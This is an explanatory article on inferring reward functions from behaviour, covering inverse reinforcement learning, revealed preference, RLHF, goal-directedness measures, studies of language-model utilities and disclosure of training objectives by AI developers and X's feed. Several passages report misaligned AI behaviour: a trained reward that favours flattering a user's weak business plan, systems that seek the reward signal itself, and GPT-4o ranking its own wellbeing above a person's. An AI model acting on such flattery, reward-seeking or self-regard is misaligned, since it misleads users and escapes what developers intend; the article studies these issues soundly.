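# Inferring reward functions from behaviour and judging decisions against unstated objectives

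## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a precise way to write down an objective. It assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers meaning better. The observed agent may be a commuter, a bee, a company's recommendation algorithm or an AI model. Preference inference is the broader activity of working out what someone values from their choices, comparisons or other feedback.

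People use these methods when nobody has written the objective down, often because writing it down is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to express as an explicit formula. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, use the example of a self-driving car merging into a congested freeway. An engineer might give the car +1 for each action that brings its speed closer to that of the car ahead and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This rewards slowing down to match the traffic but not keeping a safe distance, so the engineer has to add another term and then tune the balance between the two. Recordings of human drivers merging already exist, and the reward can be inferred from those instead.

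### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a traveller's drive from home to the office every morning can be described this way.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, such as being at home, on a clear motorway, in a jam or at the destination. An *action* is a choice open to the agent in a state. At home the traveller can take the motorway or the river road, and in a jam the traveller can stay on the motorway or leave for the side streets. *Transitions* are the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action. Here the motorway is clear with probability 3/4 and jammed with probability 1/4. For a traveller who cares only about time, the *reward function*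 is minus the number of minutes spent. The river road always takes 32 minutes and a clear motorway takes 20. A jammed motorway takes 60 minutes for a driver who stays on it and 40 for one who leaves for the side streets.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that fixes what the agent does in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards each brings, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. The *expected return* of a policy π is the average of that discounted sum over everything that might happen:

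J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. A journey ends, so the traveller's sum stays finite with γ = 1, and minutes can simply count as minutes. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses by following its policy and not the best available one: the highest J that any policy achieves, minus J(π).

| Policy | Minutes if clear | Minutes if jammed | Expected return | Regret |
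|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, side streets in a jam | 20 | 40 | −25 | 0 |
| Motorway, sit out any jam | 20 | 60 | −30 | 5 |
| River road every day | 32 | 32 | −32 | 7 |

Engineers have built a full-size version of this toy example. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues, 2023) treats the world's road network as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn, and the destination is a zero-reward state that the traveller never leaves.

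### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, given the states, actions, transitions and reward function. Reinforcement learning solves it by trial and error. When the transitions are known, one can also solve it by working backwards from the end. In a jam, taking the side streets (−40) is better than waiting (−60), so being in a jam is worth −40. Taking the motorway from home is therefore worth 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−40) = −25. This is better than the river road's −32, so the traveller should take the motorway.

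Suppose an observer watches the traveller take the river road every morning. The inverse problem is to infer a reward function from that behaviour. If the traveller is choosing well, the reward must depend on more than travel time, so the observer might add a term w for the pleasure of the river view, measured in minutes. The choice makes sense if −32 + w is at least −25, that is, if the view is worth 7 minutes or more. This gives only a lower bound on w, and in IRL many different reward functions normally fit the same behaviour.

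Even that bound depends on more than the record of journeys. When Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, he assumed that the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* gives a looser list, with sensory inputs "if needed" and the environment model "if available". The observer needs a variety of circumstances because some reveal nothing about w. When the motorway is closed, for example, the traveller would take the river road whatever the view was worth.

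The traveller's choice also depends on their model of the environment, here their belief about jams. If they believe that a jam occurs with probability q, they expect the motorway to take 20 + 20q minutes on average, which is slower than the river road once q exceeds 0.6. So a traveller who cares only about time but expects jams on two mornings in three would behave like the lover of river views. Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literature, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe this as a strong assumption. They add that methods that work directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model, make the same assumption implicitly.

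The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumed link from reward to behaviour. "Always picks the best option" is the simplest. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better options are likelier and worse ones still happen:

P(a) ∝ exp( value of a / σ )

The number σ sets how noisy the choices are; as it shrinks to zero, the agent always picks the best option. The answer can depend heavily on which model the observer adopts. Suppose the traveller takes the river road on one morning in five. If the traveller always picks the best option, only a tie explains the mixture, so the view must be worth exactly 7 minutes. Under Boltzmann rationality with σ = 5 minutes, a traveller who cares nothing for the view would take the motorway with odds of e^(7/5), or about 4 to 1,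 so the same record fits w = 0. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists interpret the formula differently. For economists, the traveller makes the best choice every morning, but takes into account something the observer cannot see, such as a passenger to drop off. In most machine-learning work, the choice itself is random.

Most methods propose a reward function, solve the forward problem for it, compare the predicted behaviour with the recorded behaviour, and adjust the reward function. They repeat these steps, solving the forward problem each time, so Barnes and colleagues had to spend much of their effort on reducing the computation it requires.

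### Why infer a reward at all

Behaviour cloning is easier than inferring a reward. It trains a model on pairs of states and actions to copy what the demonstrator did, without inferring the reasons for those actions. This is enough for many purposes, so the case for inferring a reward depends on the tasks that cloning does badly.

Prediction in a new setting is the best-known of these. Suppose the city opens a tunnel that reaches the office in 18 minutes. The copied rule "take the river road" does not cover tunnels, but a reward function does yield a prediction. If the view is worth 10 minutes, the river road is equivalent to a 22-minute trip and the traveller will switch; if it is worth 15, the traveller will stay. The bound of 7 minutes allows either value, so a loosely identified reward gives only a loose prediction. A real example comes from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very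 heavily and with little variation, so past data contain little direct evidence about a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other regimes. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

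Robotics allows a sharper comparison because researchers can change the environment and observe the result. In 2018, Fu, Luo and Levine trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The controller learned by imitation failed completely, but an agent trained on the reward function they had inferred from the demonstrations developed a new crawling gait. Their theory guarantees such transfer only under narrow conditions, including that the reward depends on states and not on actions. An inferred reward can also fail in new conditions, as imitation does. Rawat and Rust warn that a car whose inferred reward mixes up drivers' preferences with the traffic patterns of the city where they drove may do well there and fail on country roads.

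For Barnes and colleagues, the new settings were new destinations. A copied policy needs separate instructions for every destination, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. The value of a road segment is mostly the same whatever the destination, so an ordinary route-finding algorithm can use one table of rewards to plan every trip. Routes planned with their inferred reward exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of car journeys worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed baseline built from travel time and penalties. That is a large gain for a mature product, although the reward still missed the exact route about half the time despite being fitted to an enormous number of real trips.

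Inferring a reward function also makes it possible to do better than the demonstrator. An imitator of the traveller who takes the motorway and sits out every jam will sit in the jams too. An observer who infers that the traveller wants a short journey can work out that the side streets would save five minutes a day on average, but only with a behavioural model that allows for mistakes. An observer who assumes that the traveller always chooses well must conclude that the traveller dislikes side streets enough to accept a 20-minute delay to avoid them, and will recommend staying on the motorway. Imitation errors can also compound over a long task. A slightly wrong imitator drifts into situations the demonstrator never faced, makes further errors there, and can build up regret in proportion to the square of the number of steps, a result that Barnes and colleagues cite from Ross and Bagnell.

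Finally, the observer sometimes wants to know the reward for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish learning a policy from situations in which knowledge of the rewards is "a goal by itself". Biologists have this goal when they ask what a foraging bee or a singing bird is optimising, two examples from McGill University lecture slides (2024). An auditor has the same goal if, for example, a navigation app chooses the river road and a petrol station on that road pays the app's owner. A perfect copy of the app would send drivers the same way, but the auditor still wouldn't know why. The auditor wants to know whether the app's objective gives weight to passing the station, and how many minutes of drivers' time that weight is equivalent to.

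### Origins

Economists were the first to study the inverse problem. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he hoped to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that person better off. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the first. The theory assumes that preferences are consistent and don't change between purchases, which critics have disputed ever since. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function (the economists' counterpart of a reward function) exactly when the list passes a test that rules out certain cycles of preference.

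Later economists added probability and time. In 1973 Daniel McFadden modelled single choices among a few options, and in 1987 John Rust extended this work to sequences of choices, such as when to replace a piece of equipment. Economists call this approach structural estimation because it tries to estimate the preferences and beliefs underlying behaviour. Control engineers had approached the question separately, and in 1964 Rudolf Kálmán asked whether there is any objective for which a given linear control system is optimal.

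Russell's 1998 formulation brought the problem into machine learning and gave it its present name. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms require the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell saw these methods as a way to teach machines skilled behaviour by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The economic and machine-learning traditions developed separately, but Rawat and Rust show that they arrived at nearly the same equations. They still differ mostly in purpose, since economists want to forecast the effects of untried policies and computer scientists want machines that can do the task.

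### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models brought reward inference into mass use. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, because no formula measures whether an answer is helpful. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it by training it further towards the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning on model answers written by people is behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second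 network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had shown in 2017 that this approach works for Atari games and for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, with people judging only which of two short clips looked better. In mathematics and coding, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Elsewhere, they infer the reward from human choices, so it depends on their assumptions about how people choose.

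## What it means for a system to have an objective

People use the word "objective" for at least four things. A system's *stated objective* is what its owner publicly says it is for. Its *training reward* is the signal engineers used to train it. Its *intended objective* is what the designers or users want, whether or not they have written it down. A *revealed objective* is a reward function under which the system's observed behaviour makes sense.

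A hypothetical video feed shows how much the four can differ. The company says on its website that the feed finds videos its users will value. The designers want viewers to feel the next morning that their time was well spent. They can't measure that for every viewer and video, so they train the feed on minutes watched, which the servers log automatically. In the training data, people watched infuriating videos for longer, and the feed learned to rank such videos highly. It does so even for viewers who close the app when a video annoys them, although this reduces the minutes watched. An observer who records the rankings finds that the feed ranks an infuriating video equally with a calm one that the viewer would watch for three minutes longer. A reward of one point per minute watched, plus three points if the video is infuriating, fits these rankings.

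| Sense | In the video feed | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Serving users | Website, press releases |
| Training reward | Minutes watched | Training code and logs |
| Intended objective | Satisfied viewers | Internal documents, interviews, surveys |
| Revealed objective | Minutes, plus 3 for outrage | The rankings themselves |

The training reward differs from the intended objective because minutes are easier to count than satisfaction. The revealed objective differs from the training reward because the feed learned to promote outrage and does so even for viewers whose watch time it doesn't increase. Both differences arose without anyone at the company lying or wanting outrage. Training can also produce a system that seeks the reward signal for its own sake. Replacing watch time with survey scores would correct the training reward, but the feed may still favour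 outrage if the new data are as lopsided as the old.

### Two readings of "as if"

The claim that the feed behaves as if it valued outrage has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, the reward function summarises the feed's behaviour and implies nothing about its internal workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. On this view, we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. The best argument for this reading is that it works even when a system's internal workings are unknown or unlike a mind. A person can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it is trying to win, without seeing its code, and can predict what a company will do in the same way, although a company has no brain to inspect.

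On the stronger reading, something inside the system represents the goal and helps to produce the choice. The best argument for this reading is that two systems can behave identically until conditions change. Suppose one feed ranks videos by estimated watch time and another ranks them by how much shouting they contain. The rankings will match as long as more shouting means more watch time. If viewers tire of shouting, only the first feed's rankings will change, and an observer could not have used the earlier rankings to tell the feeds apart. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own method is behavioural, accept that reverse-engineering a network might identify its goals in a way that still holds after such changes, but they judged that research too immature to rely on when they wrote.

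### The reward that fits anything

On either reading, it is not enough that some reward function fits. For any policy π that picks one action in each state, define

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, it collects the maximum at every step, so its regret is zero and its behaviour is optimal. This method makes a thermostat, a stone or a broken feed a perfect maximiser. If the agent chooses by tossing coins, a reward that is the same for every action also makes its behaviour optimal. For a commuter who always takes the river road, the method assigns a reward of 1 to taking the river road. If the city then opens a tunnel, the observer can't assign the tunnel a reward until someone has seen whether the commuter uses it. Because the method rules out no behaviour in advance, the observer learns nothing by fitting such a reward to the record.

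A claim that a system has an objective is more informative when the observer restricts which reward functions are allowed. The observer can let the reward depend only on outcomes and require the same reward to explain many different choices. The observer can also require the reward to be much simpler than the behaviour, or to predict choices the observer has not yet seen.

### Consistency

Afriat's theorem gives an exact condition for a list of purchases to be consistent. In week t, the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ. This directly reveals a preference for xₜ over another basket xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more that week: pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which the economist Hal Varian named in 1982, forbids certain cycles in these preferences. If a chain of direct preferences leads from xₜ to xₛ, then xₜ must not have been strictly cheaper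 than xₛ in the week the shopper bought xₛ.

Two budgets are enough to break the rule:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and saved $3, so if a taste for apples and bread explains the purchase, the shopper must prefer the first basket. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the first basket and saved $3, so the same explanation requires the opposite preference. If the shopper had bought the baskets in the other order, each would have cost $6 when the alternative cost $9, and the two purchases would not conflict.

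GARP is the test in Afriat's theorem. A list that passes it fits a utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave, and such a function exists exactly when there are numbers uₜ (the utility of each basket) and λₜ > 0 (the value of an extra dollar that week) such that, for every pair of weeks,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

In the example, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. The reward of 1 for "whatever the shopper bought" doesn't count as a utility function, which must give a basket the same value in both weeks and must value more food above less.

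A shopper who spends all the money available can fail the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) only when the budgets cross. If prices stay fixed and the shopper's income doubles, any two baskets will pass. Passing also doesn't show that the shopper chooses by comparing baskets. A machine that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices, because that rule happens to maximise the product of the two quantities, but the machine never compares baskets.

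### Compactness and prediction

A compact objective explains many choices with few numbers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, borrowed such an objective from psychology. In their task, a speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The fitted utility is a weighted sum of three terms: conveying the true opinion, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The fit uses five parameters, along with separate answers about what each phrase literally means. On held-out choices, the mean squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random, which is a real improvement over a weak baseline. When the prompt told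 a model to be informative or to be kind, the weights moved in the expected direction, and more sharply than in people given the same goals. The weights therefore describe a model together with its instructions, and a different prompt may require different weights.

Predicting the effect of a change is a harder test than predicting more of the same. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to medical diagnosis. The researchers asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. They needed both answers because a model that calls a patient healthy may assign illness a low probability or a missed illness a low penalty. They then estimated the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions.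 The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with such penalties. The estimates still helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if someone changed its penalties, and they described its decisions better than the penalties the model reported.

### A measure of goal-directedness

IRL asks which goal a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues ask how far the system looks as if it is pursuing a goal at all, and answer with a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The calculation starts from a candidate utility function U. For each level of performance on U, one finds the policy that reaches that level while being otherwise as random as possible. In a Markov decision process these are Boltzmann policies π_β, where β plays the role of 1/σ, so a higher β means less noise. One then finds the β that best predicts the observed behaviour, and subtracts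 the score of a blind guess among the n available actions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse runs towards it 80% of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-predicting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, with β = log 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. MEG is 0 for a mouse that runs at random and for any agent whose actions cannot affect U. Doubling U doesn't change MEG, because β halves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because U with its sign reversed predicts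 its behaviour perfectly.

When U is unknown, the researcher takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. If the class included functions of the agent's own actions, this would bring back the trivial reward. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They define utilities over other variables, such as the states of the environment.

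Experiments tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff in gusty wind. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. When the goal was enlarged from one square to four, with the agent following the optimal policy for each size, MEG for the true goal fell because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fit a narrower goal made up of only those squares.

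One of their theorems implies that if the video feed's choices can affect watch time only through outrage, the feed must appear at least as goal-directed towards outrage as towards watch time. In that case MEG can't distinguish a feed whose objective is outrage from one that produces outrage to increase watch time. Computing MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. The experiments so far are tiny. A low score may only mean that the researcher left out the variable in the system's objective.

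### *Utility Engineering*

The best-known attempt to find objectives in language models by testing their consistency is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and two universities. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. A model had to reply "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order, which gave a probability for every pair they tried. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that

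P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Asking about every pair would take 124,750 comparisons. By default the procedure uses about 9,000, most of them between outcomes that look close in value, and keeps some back to test the fit.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle (x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x). The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated random responder, a baseline Mazeika and colleagues added in the NeurIPS version of their paper. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than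 60% of the time.

The study also offers evidence for the stronger reading. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's internal activity, to predict each outcome's utility. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to choices. This shows that the larger model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses that information when choosing. Testing that would require altering the internal quantity and checking whether the choices change.

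The exchange rates drew the most attention. The researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then found the numbers that gave equal utility. For GPT-4o, saving one Japanese life had about the same utility as saving ten American lives, and its own wellbeing had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive to differences between the fitted curves. If two countries share the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a, so a gap of only 2.3a yields ten to one.

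### Wording, format and incentives

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o about pairs of 11 countries from the original study. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the layout, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between two countries' human respondents.

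Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that a model with no firm preference tends to pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the utilities fit held-out choices much better. Positional habit alone therefore can't explain a ten-to-one exchange rate. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities also correlated highly across seven languages, changes of wording and punctuation, different option labels, and long stretches of unrelated computer code in the prompt. But these checks all used two options, and Khan and colleagues' result came from adding a third. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked directly, and they take the pattern across many choices as the better guide. Khan and colleagues, who note that they scored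 the answers differently, regard the preferences as largely products of the question format. The neutral answers could come from a model that values lives equally or from one that has learned to say it does.

The wording of a question can hide a regularity as well as create one. An earlier study asked OpenAI models "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, where pulling it kills one person to save several, and found GPT-4o less utilitarian than the company's reasoning models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) removed the request for advice and described the scenario without relying on its familiar name. GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time, like the other models. A test of consistency therefore has to vary the question and check which patterns remain. Changing the kind of answer can also be a severe test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments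 Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgements, such as how much a described person would pay for a given flight or hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the numbers. Because the models were estimating someone else's preferences, this result doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, but it is a reason not to assume that coherence in pairwise choices extends to other formats.

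If the fitted utilities are objectives in the ordinary sense, they should also influence what a model does when it isn't answering questions about its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models and again found coherent rankings, with 94.4% accuracy on held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the models wrote no better when told they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake.

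Text written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better and the judges could have noticed. Text written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no cause attached, so the models had also processed the sponsor's offer. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and effort is only one way a preference might influence behaviour. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences were consistent with their donation advice and refusals, but that the effects on task performance were again mixed or absent.

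## How often deployed systems leave their objective unstated

Outsiders have to infer a system's objective when they can't look it up. Some owners have a written reward function but keep it secret, though a regulator can order a company to publish it. Others publish only part of it, such as the factors the system considers but not their weights. Many systems have no written reward function to publish, because they copy people or follow fixed rules, or because a person makes the decisions.

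The most detailed counts cover companies that develop large AI models. Other evidence covers a few social media feeds and research into self-driving cars. None of these groups is a sample of all deployed systems, which also include credit scoring, hiring software and thermostats, so their figures don't give an overall rate.

### Developers of language models

Since 2023, researchers led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models have scored how much the developers of large AI models disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The scores describe the companies' flagship models from May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which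 newer models have since replaced.

Much of the fall from 58 may come from a harder test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. In earlier years a company earned a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for. The companies also changed, with four newcomers scoring between 14 and 32. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote reports for six of the others from public documents, and these scored about half as much on average. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025, but they too faced the new criteria.

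Only a few of the indicators concern what a company trained its model to do or how it wants the model to behave.

| What the company must disclose | Companies that did, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Every stage of training | About half |
| The purpose or effect of each stage | About half |
| Capabilities it optimised for after the initial training on text | 7 |
| Safety measures it added after that initial training | 8 |
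| Policy on the model's behaviour (four indicators) | 3 met all four, 1 met none |

The two indicators on training stages and their purposes changed little from earlier years, so their scores can be compared over time more reliably. Wan and colleagues report a decline on both. At least five of the 13 companies earned neither point. OpenAI scored zero on both, and Meta stopped disclosing information it had disclosed in 2024. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on all 34 indicators about the resources and methods used to build a model. Anthropic scored at most three points in that group, all for describing how it acquires data.

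A company can earn the point for training objectives without publishing a reward, by describing the intent of each stage ("making the model less harmful" is enough), the quantity the training minimises, or the measured effect on the model. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google the point for a general account of its methods. Google wrote that it uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback to align the model to its "policies and desiderata". A reader learns which techniques Google used and roughly why, but not how its training would score two competing answers, so "about half" is a generous estimate of how many companies publish their training reward.

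In its answer on training stages, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI cited its announcement that it had increased training compute by "an additional order of magnitude" by scaling reinforcement learning, but it did not describe what the reinforcement learning rewarded. The company also scored zero on disclosure of the instructions it gives to people who create training data. Those instructions matter because the human judgements behind a reward model depend partly on what the company asked the judges to look for.

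### Constitutions and model specifications

Companies are more open about how they want their models to behave, earning an average of 67% of the points on the four behaviour indicators. Two of these directly concern intended behaviour, covering which behaviours the company permits, restricts or prohibits and what characteristics it wants responses to have. The other two concern the default system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) and whether users can see the text a model writes while reasoning. Anthropic met all four, although it earned no points for disclosing its training stages or objectives.

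The two results are compatible because a description of good behaviour differs from a training reward. OpenAI publishes such a description, the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one it calls a constitution, both in ordinary language. To train on such a document, a company has to turn it into examples, comparisons or scores, any of which can depart from the text.

Suppose a developer specifies that the model should tell users when their business plan is weak. The developer shows people pairs of replies to weak plans, and they prefer the encouraging reply to the frank one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted under Boltzmann rationality with σ = 1 will score the encouraging reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The training reward then favours the reply that the specification discourages, and nobody could learn this from reading the specification.

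The developer could instead have another language model grade each reply against the specification. The specification would then influence the reward directly, but the reward would still be the grader's score, even when that score was wrong. For example, a reply that the grader mistook for frank would score as well as a frank one.

A published specification gives outsiders a standard for judging the model's behaviour. If the model flatters someone with a weak plan, outsiders can point to the sentence it violated. But they can't tell from the document whether the training reward caused the flattery, or how much accuracy the model would give up to please a user.

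### The feed on X

X, formerly Twitter, has partly published the objective behind its feed. It is the only major social network to have released parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep their code proprietary and publish limited documentation, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026).

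On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see. Ten days later X's engineers released code for the "For You" feed. For each candidate post, a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1 estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of 15 actions. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

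score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·P(repost) + … + w₁₅·P(report)

Eleven of the actions suggest interest, including following the author, watching a video and lingering on the post. The other four, which have negative weights, are marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking the author. Later steps lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

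In 2026 X withheld the values of the weights "for security reasons", although they can decide which post comes first. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of reposting post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 1% and 2%. If reposts and replies count equally, A ranks first, with a score of 0.06 to B's 0.03. If a reply counts as much as 27 reposts, B ranks first, with 0.55 to A's 0.32. Engadget reports that Twitter gave replies this value when it published its weights in 2023, and that a reply which drew a response from the original author was worth 75.

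The release also omitted the trained network, its training data and the code for ranking advertisements. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that outsiders have the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" and said it does not allow auditing.

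Still, a list of actions is informative even without weights. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter's 2023 formula appeared not to use implicit signals such as pausing over a post. He welcomed this because such signals promote content that people stare at but would never choose to share. The 2026 list includes the time a user spends on a post, so an outsider can see that X added this signal, but not how much it affects the ranking.

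If the weights were published only once, they would soon be out of date. In 2023 Twitter stored them separately from the code because it adjusted them often, and it changed the public file soon after releasing it. In 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. Even an up-to-date formula wouldn't show why the company chose those weights. Engagement is also a poor guide to what people prefer.

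### What European law requires of feeds

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses the problem of unstated objectives by requiring online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of any recommender systems they use, in plain language, in their terms and conditions. Platforms must give the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

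The article calls for reasons, which X's code does not contain, but it doesn't mention numerical weights. A platform could address both points in the article by writing that it gives most importance to watch time because watch time indicates interest. A reader still couldn't tell from this which of two videos the feed would rank first.

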